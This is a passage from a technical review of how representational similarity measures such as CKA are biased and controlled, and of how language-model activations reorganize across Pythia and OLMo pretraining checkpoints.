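Real activations usually have a lower floor than random numbers, because much of their variance lies along a few directions. The floor depends on the participation ratio, γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along perpendicular directions. This ratio equals *p*, the number of directions, if they all have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For *n* inputs, the floor for two checkpoints is √(γ₁γ₂ / ((*n* + γ₁)(*n* + γ₂))), or γ/(*n* + γ) if their ratios are equal. If both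 ratios are 50, the floor for 1,000 inputs is about 0.05, however wide the layer is.

But γ can change during training, and the floor changes with it. Suppose γ is 50 at an early checkpoint and 500 at the final one. With 1,000 inputs, the floor for comparing the two is 0.13. It rises to 0.33 as the γ of later checkpoints approaches 500, so the convergence curve would rise by 0.2 without any real gain in similarity.

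Murphy and colleagues showed how misleading the bias can be. They compared two image classifiers with fMRI and MEG recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same images. They then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling left the ordinary CKA scores unchanged for MEG and lowered them only slightly for fMRI. Debiased CKA gave zero for the shuffled recordings. For the unshuffled recordings, it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

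Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with the estimator HSIC₁, which leaves out the diagonals of the tables. The debiased score can be negative. For the four-input matrices [u, v] and [u, w], the ordinary score is 0.5 and the debiased score is −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging brings back some of the bias, so it is better to keep the negative values.

Debiasing does not remove all of the bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. One reason is that CKA is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not generally give an unbiased result. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that this remaining bias was much smaller than the bias they set out to correct, which comes from recording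 only some of the neurons.

Debiased CKA is too low when only some of the neurons are recorded. In one simulation by Chun and colleagues, two populations of neurons represent the inputs identically, so the true score is 1. With 200 neurons recorded from each population and a participation ratio of 300, their formula predicts a score of 0.40. This is a serious problem for brain research, where electrodes reach only a fraction of the cells. In a language model, researchers can record every dimension of a layer, so the problem arises only if they keep a sample of the dimensions to save storage.

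Xiong and colleagues study a related measure that does have an unbiased estimator, the centered kernel distance (CKD):

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

CKD avoids CKA's division, but this makes it sensitive to scale, a disadvantage when comparing checkpoints. If all vectors double in length between two checkpoints, the kernel matrix K becomes 4K, and the distance is three times the norm of K. Two unrelated representations of equal size are only about 1.4 times that norm apart. Longer vectors could therefore produce a larger distance than a complete reorganization of the representation. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is better than other measures and recommend using several together.

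The simplest check for this bias is to recompute the score on half the inputs. For 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, going from 10,000 to 5,000 inputs raises the floor from 0.29 to 0.45, whereas a debiased score should stay about the same. Shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the score measures the floor directly. The formula (score − floor)/(1 − floor) then approximately corrects an ordinary score. For example, it turns a score of 0.90 with a floor of 0.80 into 0.5. Debiased CKA is better when the activations are still available, but the formula is useful for published scores.

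### Extreme tokens and dominant directions

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA when part of a representation moves. They take a centered activation matrix, keep a fraction ρ of its rows in place and shift all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As this distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the shifted matrix approaches

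ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √γ

where m is the mean of the unmoved rows, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the rows, and γ is again the participation ratio.

Suppose half of the sentences have plural subjects, and training shifts their vectors parallel to the boundary that a probe uses to separate them from sentences with singular subjects. The probe works exactly as well as before, but CKA falls towards 0.1 if ‖m‖² is 1% of the average squared length and γ is 100.

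Davari and colleagues point out that such a shift doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. This argument is weaker for transformers, which usually rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If the shift is large, the rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector, which changes the next layer's output.

A single token can make CKA misleadingly low or high. Suppose two checkpoints represent 10,000 tokens identically, with a participation ratio of 100, except that one token's vector points in a new direction at the second checkpoint. If that vector is 32 times as long as a typical one, ordinary CKA is about 0.71, and if it is 100 times as long, CKA is about 0.10. But if the same token's vector is 100 times as long as a typical one at both checkpoints, CKA is about 0.99, even if the other 9,999 vectors are unrelated between checkpoints.

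A long vector that is alone in its direction doesn't affect debiased CKA, because its only large entry is on the diagonal of the table, which debiasing leaves out. Two long vectors that point the same way still change the score, since their dot product is off the diagonal. In the example, two such tokens at 100 times the typical length would lower the debiased score to about 0.07.

In many trained transformers, the first token of each text has a vector far longer than the rest, with most of its length in the same few dimensions. A model with random weights has no such vectors, so they must appear during training. Once they do, checkpoints from before and after score low against each other, while checkpoints within either period score high. The similarity matrix then has two blocks with a sharp edge between them, as it would if the whole representation had changed. To distinguish the two cases,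 a researcher can plot the ratio of the longest to the median vector length at every checkpoint. If the ratio jumps at the edge between the blocks, the blocks may disappear when the scores are recomputed without those tokens.

In the best-documented case, Nguyen and colleagues compared all the layers of an image classifier with each other and found that in large networks, a long run of layers had almost identical representations. Removing the direction of greatest variance from each layer nearly erased this block. The follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that direction to a small group of images with similar backgrounds, which were blue in one training run and white in another. Some of these images had projections onto the direction that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. Leaving out the 10% of images with the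 largest projections eliminated the block in all three runs, and in one run 1% was enough. Plain images in the same background colour produced even longer activation vectors than the originals, which confirms that colour was the cause.

The block formed early in training, but the images that dominated it kept changing, which helps explain the low similarity between early checkpoints and the final one. The score depends largely on which images dominate at each checkpoint and reveals little about the other images.

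These results don't entirely discredit CKA. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of the layers inside the block with little loss of accuracy, so the high similarity between these layers did reflect how little they contributed. Extreme vectors may also have a function in the model. If they do, their appearance is a real change and worth reporting, though it isn't a change in how the model represents ordinary tokens.

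The most reliable remedy is to leave out the extreme tokens:

- Exclude the first position of every text.
- Find the 1% of tokens with the longest vectors at each checkpoint, combine the lists, and remove all of these tokens from every matrix. Using a different list for each checkpoint would change the inputs along with the model.
- If one direction still holds most of the variance, remove it from both matrices and report the score with and without it. The direction may encode something useful, so the score without it should not simply replace the original.

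Limiting extreme values is a milder option. Wang and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile of absolute size and scaled every vector to length 1 before computing debiased CKA. This prevents a single token from dominating, but it may not help if many extreme tokens share a direction. In the image classifiers, a kernel based on cosines, which ignores length, weakened the block, but only removing the dominant images eliminated it.

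### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Two models can have similar representations because their inputs share the same pattern of similarities. Input statistics can inflate similarity scores unless a researcher corrects for them, according to 2022 work by Cui, Kumar and colleagues cited in *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026).

In language models, repeated words are an obvious source of such agreement. An untrained model gives each word in its vocabulary a random vector. The vectors depend on the seed, but within each model, every occurrence of "the" has the same vector, and different words have nearly perpendicular ones. If all vectors have length 1, the entry for two occurrences of the same word is 1 in both tables, while the other entries are random with a variance of 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. If two randomly chosen tokens are the same word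 with probability *q*, CKA between the two embedding layers is about *qd*/(1 + *qd*), even with unlimited inputs. At *q* = 1% and *d* = 768, the CKA between two untrained models is 0.88.

Neither debiasing nor more text lowers this score, because the two models really do have the same pattern of similarities. Shuffling the inputs doesn't expose the problem because it also breaks the match between words, so the score drops to its baseline as expected. Comparing two untrained models does expose it.

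Usama and Chang ran this control with 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. They conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

The CKA scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the paper's formula is ordinary CKA and the number of inputs is small. With 800 inputs and 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, even unrelated representations would score 0.84. Usama and Chang also report a score of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but with so few inputs, unrelated representations can score close to 1. Their second metric gives stronger evidence. On average, untrained models shared 59% of each problem's five nearest neighbours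 and trained models shared 44%, whereas chance would give less than 1%. The agreement between untrained models is therefore real, but it may come from the problems as much as from the architecture. The problems come from four collections that differ in wording and format, and even random weights preserve some of these differences.

To correct for the inputs, a researcher can build a third table, M, of how similar the inputs are before any learning, for example from word identity or from the step 0 checkpoint. The researcher then subtracts from each of K and L the multiple of M that best fits it, and computes CKA on what remains. Suppose that K and L each consist of M plus a part of their own, that these parts are unrelated to each other and to M, and that M has twice the norm of either part. CKA is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 before the correction and 0 after it. The correction can remove too much,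 however, because keeping similar inputs close together is also useful in a trained model, and the subtraction removes that similarity as well.

Two simpler methods avoid this choice. The researcher can include each word only once in the sample, or shuffle rows only among occurrences of the same word. The second method preserves any similarity due to word identity. If the score barely falls after shuffling, the similarity between the two checkpoints comes from word identity and hardly at all from context.

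### Similarity and function

If two checkpoints give different outputs, their final output vectors must differ, but an intermediate layer may be identical in both. Two models can also behave the same way with different intermediate representations. Researchers therefore need to measure how well similarity tracks behavior for each metric and kind of model.

In Ding and colleagues' tests on BERT, CKA tracked function less well than PWCCA, which is based on CCA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a test in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, and CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the change in function better than CCA-based metrics did. Replacing CKA with a CCA-based metric would therefore not always help.

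How well a similarity score predicts differences in task performance also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested this for pairs of image models. The relationship was strong on datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of object, but varied widely on mixed datasets and was consistently weak on specialized ones. The study also found that linear CKA, CKA with a Gaussian kernel and representational similarity analysis gave highly correlated results across models. This suggests that the choice among the three matters little, but they all compare pairwise similarities, so they can all miss the same change.

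Usama and Chang found that pairs of language models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was also higher on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). The two groups contained 201 and 224 problems, so sample size can't explain the gap, but a difference in participation ratio might. Nearest-neighbour similarity followed the same pattern. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones.

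They also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This drop supports their view that the models encode problems similarly but process them differently. It doesn't directly show that the models reason differently, because late layers also prepare the next word, and each model has its own vocabulary and output format. The drop could be much smaller for checkpoints of a single run, which share both.

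Model stitching, which Brown and colleagues used to join the early layers of one BERT model to the later layers of another, tests function more directly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on image classifiers. CKA sometimes deviated considerably from the similarity found by stitching. It was also harder to interpret, since a CKA of 0.8 has no practical meaning without a reference, while a stitched model's accuracy or loss does. With checkpoints, one could stitch the first half of an early checkpoint to the second half of a later one and measure the loss on held-out text. A low loss would mean that the later checkpoint's layers can still use the early checkpoint's representation, even if CKA has fallen.

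Davari and colleagues developed an optimization procedure that can make CKA high or low while leaving the network's outputs nearly the same, so a change in CKA is not sufficient evidence of a change in function. Their result does not show that ordinary training often changes CKA without changing function, since the usual training loss has no term for CKA.

CKA can also fall when distances stretch without changing their order. For example, the distances between inputs have the same order in [1.1u, v] and [10u, v], where u and v are the four-input vectors from before. In both matrices, input 1 is closest to input 2, then input 3, then input 4. CKA between the matrices is only 0.78, because the distances that depend on u are about nine times as large in the second. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA responds to such order-preserving changes in general, while the overlap of nearest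 neighbours does not. If CKA falls and neighbour overlap stays high, the relative sizes of the distances have changed, but each input still has mostly the same neighbours.

The angle arccos(CKA) is a better measure than 1 − CKA for clustering checkpoints or adding up the change along a training run, because 1 − CKA is not a true distance. Suppose the centered tables of three successive checkpoints are each 30 degrees apart in the same direction. The angles add up to the 60 degrees between the first and last checkpoints, but 1 − CKA is 0.13 for each neighbouring pair and 0.5 from first to last.

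### A table of controls

The controls below supplement the random-walk baseline, which accounts for steady drift. Most need little beyond the activations a study already has, but one needs a second training run, which Pythia provides for five of its smaller sizes. A study that claims a transition should also report the loss at the same checkpoints, since none of these controls measures the model's output.

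| Control | How to run it | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Shuffle the rows of one matrix many times and recompute the score | The average stays well above 0, so the sample is too small for ordinary CKA | Agreement due to repeated words; extreme tokens at the same rows in both matrices |
| Untrained model | Compare step 0 checkpoints from two seeds on the same inputs | The score is close to that of the trained checkpoints, so words, positions or architecture may explain it | Artefacts that appear only during training, such as extreme activations |
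| Two seeds | Repeat the analysis on a second run, and compare the two runs at equal steps | The supposed transition is missing, or occurs at a very different step | Artefacts that occur in every run |
| Outliers removed | Drop first tokens and the longest 1% of vectors from all matrices; then remove the largest direction | A block or a sudden drop disappears | Changes too small to affect CKA in the first place |
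| Second metric | Compute neighbour overlap and Procrustes distance on the same matrices | Only one metric shows the change, so it may concern proportions or small directions | Problems that affect all the metrics, such as unsuitable texts or wrong checkpoint files |

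## When representations reorganize during pretraining

In checkpoint studies of Pythia and OLMo, a model's activations change most within the first few billion tokens of training. They keep changing long after that, often while accuracy on the task being studied stays flat, and the studies differ on how soon they settle. Points in training are given below in tokens, and Pythia's full run is 300 billion tokens.

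### The first four billion tokens

The earliest change that anyone has dated is the sudden rise in variation between broad categories of tokens in Pythia, at 67 to 134 million tokens. To measure it, Abrahao grouped the positions in a text by the token that comes next, then sorted those tokens into ten categories by clustering their average vectors at the final checkpoint. The variance of the activations in the second-to-last layer then splits exactly into three parts:

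- variance between the ten categories
- variance between different next tokens in the same category
- variance between different contexts of the same next token

Dividing each part by the total gives a share, which does not change if all the vectors grow longer.

In Pythia, the share between categories stays near 0.03 until step 16, grows severalfold between steps 32 and 64, and peaks at 0.15 to 0.21 between steps 64 and 512, before 1.1 billion tokens. It then falls to about 0.06, reaching its low point between 8 and 67 billion tokens, depending on model size. In four of the six sizes, it then rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-160M, it goes from 0.065 at 8 billion tokens to 0.114 at the end. The recovery is slight in Pythia-6.9B, and Pythia-1B ends even lower, at 0.046, which Abrahao cannot explain. The share due to context does roughly the opposite, dropping to between 0.66 and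 0.68 around the time the share between categories peaks and later climbing above 0.83.

The early jump is the best-supported reorganization in this literature. A change of scale cannot produce it, and drift is an unlikely cause, because random changes to the weights carry no information about the next token. The jump also happens within a single doubling of the training text, so it counts as a transition even on a logarithmic axis. But it could happen without the model learning any grammar. A noun or an adjective usually follows "the", so a model that has only learned which tokens tend to follow which would separate broad categories of next tokens. Abrahao notes that models acquire such simple statistics in this period.

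The late recovery is less certain, because the categories come from the final checkpoint. Clusters fitted to one checkpoint should explain more of the variance at and near that checkpoint than earlier in training. The early peak appears despite this bias, but the bias could create some of the later rise. Abrahao therefore repeated the analysis on OLMo 2 1B with parts of speech, which are defined without reference to the model. The share still peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and partly recovered to 0.084, so clustering alone does not explain the recovery in that model.

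For OLMo 2 1B, Abrahao fixed four criteria before extracting any trained checkpoint, and three were met. The fourth required the ratio of variance within categories to the distance between them to worsen by a factor of at least 1.3 after its best point, but it worsened by 1.21. With the clustered categories, the share is 0.002 at step 0, 0.201 at the first trained checkpoint (0.6 billion tokens), 0.083 at 21 billion and 0.124 at 1.3 trillion. Abrahao points out that the low point, at 21 billion tokens, falls inside Pythia's range. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the neighbouring checkpoints are at 0.6 and about 42 billion tokens, and the true low point could be anywhere between them.

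Subject-verb agreement emerges after the jump in category structure. At 134 million tokens, Pythia-1B does little better than chance on the agreement sentences in BLiMP, and by 4.2 billion it passes more than 90% of them. This rise spans 1.4% of the training tokens, but nearly a third of a logarithmic axis. Bayazit and colleagues, who measured it, label the two checkpoints 128 million and 4 billion, apparently because they count 2 million tokens per step. They also note a smaller change of pace near 1 billion tokens. By then the model handles irregular plurals such as "women", but it doesn't master sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb until 4 billion. It is plausible that agreement would come after category structure, because agreement across a clause requires information from a distant token, while the model can guess the next token's category from the current token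 alone.

Over the same period, their map of cosines between middle-layer activations changes markedly. The map is weaker evidence of reorganization than the accuracy, partly because random drift would also produce low similarity. A random walk that started at zero would have a cosine of only 0.18 between steps 64 and 2,000. The cosine is also sensitive to any offset that all sentences share, which CKA removes by centering. If the same offset makes up 80% of every vector's squared length at two checkpoints, the cosine is 0.8 even when the rest is unrelated. A block of similar checkpoints could therefore mean that an offset appeared and stayed in place while the differences between sentences kept changing. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean vector before computing the cosines would settle this.

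Bayazit and colleagues found that OLMo-1B, a first-generation OLMo model, changes in more distinct stages. Accuracy and activation similarity rise at about 2 billion tokens, and further changes follow at 4 billion and near 33 billion. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, accuracy has jumped on every agreement subtask by 6 billion tokens, but the size of the jump differs between languages, such as English and Arabic. The researchers identified these points from plots of accuracy and similarity, so the token counts are approximate, and the changes at 2 and 4 billion tokens in OLMo may be parts of one longer rise.

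### Approaching the final state

Diehl Martinez and colleagues asked how early in training each layer of Pythia resembles its final version. They used five model sizes from 70M to 2.8B and 27 checkpoints of each: step 0, the ten powers of two up to 512, steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps to 143,000. At each checkpoint, they used linear CKA to compare the output of each attention or feed-forward part with that part's output at the end of training.

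| Model | Attention, CKA at 20% of training (60 billion tokens) | Feed-forward, CKA at 20% of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-70M and 160M | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

These are averages over layers, read between the checkpoints at 48 and 69 billion tokens. In models of every size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. In the larger models, more of the later layers also approached it early, while many layers in the small models reached it only towards the end of training.

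The paper concludes that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilize within the first 20% of training. That conclusion is too strong for scores of 0.7 and 0.8, which correspond to angles of 46 and 37 degrees between the two tables of similarities. The difference between large and small models is better supported. The 2.8B model's scores are above the 0.5 that an idealized random walk with a cosine learning-rate schedule would reach. The small models' curves also rise less steadily, which drift does not easily explain, because a random walk's expected similarity to its end point only increases.

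Besides size, these models differ in peak learning rate and perhaps in training data. The 2.8B model's peak learning rate was about a sixth of the 70M model's. Smaller updates keep the weights closer to where they started, which by itself can make an early checkpoint resemble a late one. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used the deduplicated version of every size. For 2.8B, this avoids the repeated checkpoints in the standard repository, and a rising curve confirms that they did not load copies of the final model. But if the deduplicated 2.8B model was trained on the standard Pile, as the evidence from retraining suggests, the largest model in the comparison had different training text from the other four.

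Sample size could matter even more, because CKA's small-sample bias favours wider models. The bias would be negligible with all 2.1 million tokens of the last training batch, but the paper does not specify how many it used.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues also looked for a cause in the weights. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they divided the singular values by their sum, took the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares, and divided this effective rank by the number of columns. The result is near 1 if the layer can write about equally strongly in all the directions available to it. Attention layers with a high value tended to converge early, meaning that they reached a CKA of at least 0.45 by 10% of training. The correlation between having a high value and converging early, both treated as yes-or-no variables, was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model.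 For feed-forward layers, it was 0.63 in the 70M model and 0.11 in the 2.8B model. The perfect correlation is weak evidence because the 70M model has only six layers and the thresholds were set by hand. The researchers describe the link as purely correlational and propose raising a layer's rank to see whether it then converges faster.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (ITDA) repeated the convergence test with a different measure and only partly confirmed the result. ITDA builds a dictionary from a model's own activations. It processes a set of texts and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors already in the dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, it adds the vector to the dictionary, labelled with its text and token. The similarity between two checkpoints is the number of labels their dictionaries share divided by the number of distinct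 labels across the two.

In Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, sampled every 10,000 steps, the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 to their final state during the last third of training. No other layer converged, and at the second-to-last checkpoint, similarity to the final state decreased with each successive layer. Both studies find that earlier layers settle first. Their findings on the remaining layers conflict less than they may seem to, because the ITDA study included none of the larger models for which Diehl Martinez and colleagues report early stability.

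ITDA is also a much stricter measure than CKA. CKA can be 0.9 even when directions with little variance have changed, while an ITDA similarity of 1 requires identical lists of vectors. One different entry early in the list can change which vectors are added later, so small differences can grow. Scale may also matter, because doubling a vector's length quadruples its squared error while the threshold stays fixed. ITDA still distinguishes layers well. When the researchers matched layers across GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds, ITDA was right in 88% of cases, compared with 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA. The timing of its convergence is harder to interpret, because Pythia's learning rate is at most a third of its peak throughout the last third of training.

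### Word vectors

A transformer's input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer, allow a more direct test because people have rated the similarity of many English words. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, compared these ratings with the distances between word vectors at 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. In Pythia, the correlation with one set of ratings, SimLex-999, was close to its final level within 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. They also tested whether words of the same part of speech, or verbs that take the same kinds of objects, have closer vectors. Correlations across the semantic and syntactic measures peaked at about 15% of training, or 45 billion tokens in Pythia.

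This evidence has an advantage over convergence curves. The ratings do not come from the final checkpoint, so a rising correlation with them cannot result from drift towards an arbitrary end point. The study also includes random word groups of the same sizes as the verb classes, and its semantic results were almost the same with three different distance measures.

The results for OLMo-7B are very similar in shape, but a similar fraction of its training covers much more text. OLMo-7B trained on more than two trillion tokens, and 15% of that exceeds Pythia's entire run. Plotting both models against tokens would show whether the peak falls at the same token count, which would make the amount of text the more likely cause, or at the same fraction of training, in which case it may depend on the learning-rate schedule, which stretches with the length of the run.

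Papadimitriou and Prince found that frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", settled sooner than rare ones. Rare words kept some of the relations their random initial vectors happened to have. Much of this may be due to the number of updates each vector receives. A row of the input embedding matrix gets a gradient only if its token occurs in the batch. A word that occurs once in 20 million tokens is in roughly one Pythia batch out of ten, whereas "the" is in every one. Testing whether function words settle early because of their grammatical role would require comparing them with equally frequent nouns and verbs, or plotting each word's change against the number of times the model has processed it.

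### Expansion and concentration of variance

Activations can also change in how many directions they use. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* followed this in Pythia and OLMo 2 with two numbers, both computed from the vectors at the last token of each text. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of the variance along the *i*-th perpendicular direction, in descending order. The first number is RankMe:

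RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

RankMe is 4 when four directions have equal variance, and 1.18 when one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each. The participation ratio is similar, at 4 and 1.06 in these cases, but it gives somewhat less weight to low-variance directions.

The second number, α, measures how fast the variances fall off, assuming the *i*-th variance is proportional to *i*^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, RankMe is about 180 in the first case and about 5 in the second. RankMe and α both come from the same list of variances, so a fall in one and a rise in the other are not independent evidence.

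In both model families, the two numbers pass through three phases while the loss falls almost steadily:

1. **Warm-up.** RankMe drops quickly as variance collapses onto a few directions. This coincides with the initial rise of the learning rate, which in Pythia lasts for the first 1% of training, or about 3 billion tokens. The model's output at this stage is repetitive and hardly depends on the context.
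2. **Expansion.** RankMe grows by a factor of two to three as variance spreads over more directions. The study calls this phase "entropy-seeking".
3. **Concentration.** Variance gathers in the leading directions again and RankMe falls. The study calls this phase "compression-seeking".

The sequence appears at every model size examined and with different text samples. The researchers also note possible further rounds of expansion and concentration late in the training of OLMo 2 7B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Pythia. Pythia's training may therefore have been too short to show more than three phases.

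The study connected the phases with behaviour by comparing the probabilities that Pythia models and a simple lookup model assign to answers. The lookup model finds the longest preceding context that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72% of the matching contexts were four tokens or shorter. Pythia's agreement with the lookup model rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both later phases, while accuracy on TriviaQA improved mainly during the concentration. The researchers conclude that models first learn short-range statistics and then longer-range dependencies.

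This order is plausible and fits the early jump in category structure, but the phases may not cause the improvement in performance. Many quantities rise at some point during training, so some will coincide with one of the three broad phases by chance. In the study's own experiment on finished models, removing the ten leading directions changed SciQ accuracy by about one percentage point or less in all six models. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The directions that gain variance during the concentration are therefore nearly dispensable for this test, at least at the end of training. The same directions dominate CKA, so a high CKA to the final checkpoint may reveal little about what the model needs to answer such questions.

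The collapse during warm-up and the early peak in category structure may be the same event. With ten categories, the variance between them lies in at most nine directions, so a rise in the between-category share of variance puts more of the variance into few directions. But a large fall in RankMe would require more than this rise, because in a layer with 768 dimensions, RankMe can still reach about 742 when the share is 0.05 and about 516 when it is 0.20. Abrahao suggests computing both measures on the same checkpoints but leaves this to later work.

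### Change after accuracy levels off

Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement stays roughly constant from 4 billion tokens to the end of training, but its middle-layer activations keep changing. OLMo-1B's accuracy mostly levels off after 33 billion tokens and BLOOM-1B's after 55 billion, but their activations also keep changing until training ends, at 3 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B and 341 billion for BLOOM-1B. Morcos and colleagues regarded such late change in their recurrent models as noise, but some of the late change in transformers is more orderly.

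Bayazit and colleagues studied how a model comes to prefer the correct verb by using a crosscoder, a small network trained to describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and only a few features are active on any token. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop at each checkpoint if a feature were set to zero, then divided the size of each effect by the sum of the sizes across checkpoints. A feature with the values 0, 0.01 and 0.99 at three checkpoints therefore has almost all of its effect at the last one.

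A comparison of Pythia-1B at about 1, 4 and 300 billion tokens found that the last two checkpoints shared most of their important features, as their equal accuracy on agreement would suggest, but many features were specific to one of them. A feature that detects compound nouns in scientific writing mattered only at 4 billion tokens, and one that detects prepositions mattered almost only at 300 billion. Early features tended to respond to particular word endings, such as "-ans", and later ones to whole grammatical classes. The model thus seems to have replaced part of its method for computing agreement without becoming more accurate.

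Some of this turnover may come from the method. Crosscoder training penalizes the length of each feature's vector at each checkpoint, which can push a weak vector to zero and make a faint feature seem absent. A detector for "man" has 52% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end. The model could have lost this detector and learned it again, but the same pattern would appear if the crosscoder had split a single feature differently at the middle checkpoint. The researchers trained crosscoders from three random seeds and got consistently accurate reconstructions, but this does not show that the individual features recur across seeds. They concede that assigning meanings to features by hand is partly subjective.

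Word embeddings are a simpler example of orderly late change. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the embeddings kept changing rapidly after the linguistic correlations peaked, and that input and output embeddings became less alike. The words that moved most in the last 85% of training were rare and often technical, and they moved closer to their own inflected forms. The embeddings also increasingly reflected word frequency, with words of similar frequency moving closer together. Neither trend would show up in a test of common words such as SimLex-999, so a plateau on that test does not mean that the model has finished learning word meanings.

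The 1.5- to 1.8-fold recovery in category structure is another late change with a recognizable direction. Abrahao attributes it to the demands of prediction. The model needs context to choose between two tokens of the same category, and Abrahao proves for pairs of tokens that this choice requires a minimum variance within the category. Variance between categories remains useful because the model must also predict the category. The proof explains why variance within categories cannot disappear, but it doesn't show when the share of variance between categories should fall or rise. Abrahao presents this explanation as consistent with the curves but doesn't test it experimentally.

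### Learning-rate decay and midtraining

Late in training, the learning rate falls, and in OLMo 2 the data also change. Smaller updates make checkpoints more alike even if the model learns nothing new. Pythia's checkpoints can't be used to separate this effect from learning, because the learning rate declines over almost the whole run.

Abrahao compared the last first-stage checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with a model released after the second stage, often called midtraining. The share of variance between categories fell from 0.108 to 0.104, which Abrahao calls a first indication that the second stage trims category structure. This evidence is very weak, because the difference is small and comes from one pair of models. The share had already fallen from 0.124 to 0.108 between 1.3 and 4 trillion tokens of the first stage, so the second stage may only have continued that decline. If the later model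 is the final release, it is an average of three models, and averaging alone could change the variance.

OLMo 2's second stage would allow a better test. Comparing its three runs before their weights are averaged shows how much of a change depends on the particular run. Separating the effect of the learning rate from that of the data would also require a run that continues with the first stage's data while the learning rate falls to zero. If the activations change as much in that run as in the real second stage, the new data are not responsible for the change.

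Changes at the start of training may also depend on the learning-rate schedule. In Pythia, the learning rate rises until about 3 billion tokens, and the collapse of variance, the peak in category structure and most of the rise in agreement accuracy all occur during or just after this period. Retraining a small Pythia model with a warm-up half as long would show whether these events move with the schedule or stay at the same number of tokens. This would take only about 5 billion tokens, less than 2% of a full run.

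### How far the studies agree

The studies agree most on the order of early events. Broad categories of next tokens separate by about 0.1 billion training tokens, accuracy on grammatical agreement rises until about 4 billion, and similarities between word vectors approach their final level by about 21 billion. Each finding uses a different measurement, and two of them draw on data from outside the model, namely BLiMP's grammatical judgments and people's ratings of words. However, the findings come from Pythia models of different sizes, and the order has not been checked within a single model.

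Some of the other agreement could arise without a common cause in the models. Similarity to the final checkpoint rises in any training run, so the convergence results in different layers and sizes would agree to some extent even if all the models drifted at random. CKA, RankMe and the variance shares all depend heavily on the directions with the most variance, so they could all change at once if a few tokens acquired extremely long vectors during training. For instance, the total variance would grow and the share of it between categories would fall, even if the model still represented ordinary tokens the same way. Recomputing the measures without the longest vectors would show whether this contributes to the decline after the early peak.

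The studies follow one run per model size, so none of them shows how much the timing of these changes varies with the seed. The different sizes of Pythia are not fully independent repetitions either, because EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order. The extra runs already available in *PolyPythias* are enough to repeat the comparison of category shares, and most of the convergence study, across seeds. Repetition matters most for two claims. One is the late recovery in category structure, which does not occur in one model size and barely occurs in another. The other is the faster convergence of larger models, which would require new training runs to test across seeds for sizes above 410M.

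The table lists the changes roughly in the order they begin. Timings for Pythia use the exact number of tokens per step, so they differ slightly from those in some of the studies.

| Study | Model | Measure | When the change falls (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahao | Pythia, several sizes | Share of variance between categories of next token | Jump at 0.07 to 0.13 billion; peak by 1.1 billion; low point at 8 to 67 billion; partial recovery in most sizes |
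| *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* | Pythia and OLMo 2 | RankMe and α | Collapse during learning-rate warm-up (about the first 3 billion in Pythia), then expansion, then concentration |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B | Cosine of middle-layer activations; BLiMP accuracy | 0.13 to 4.2 billion |
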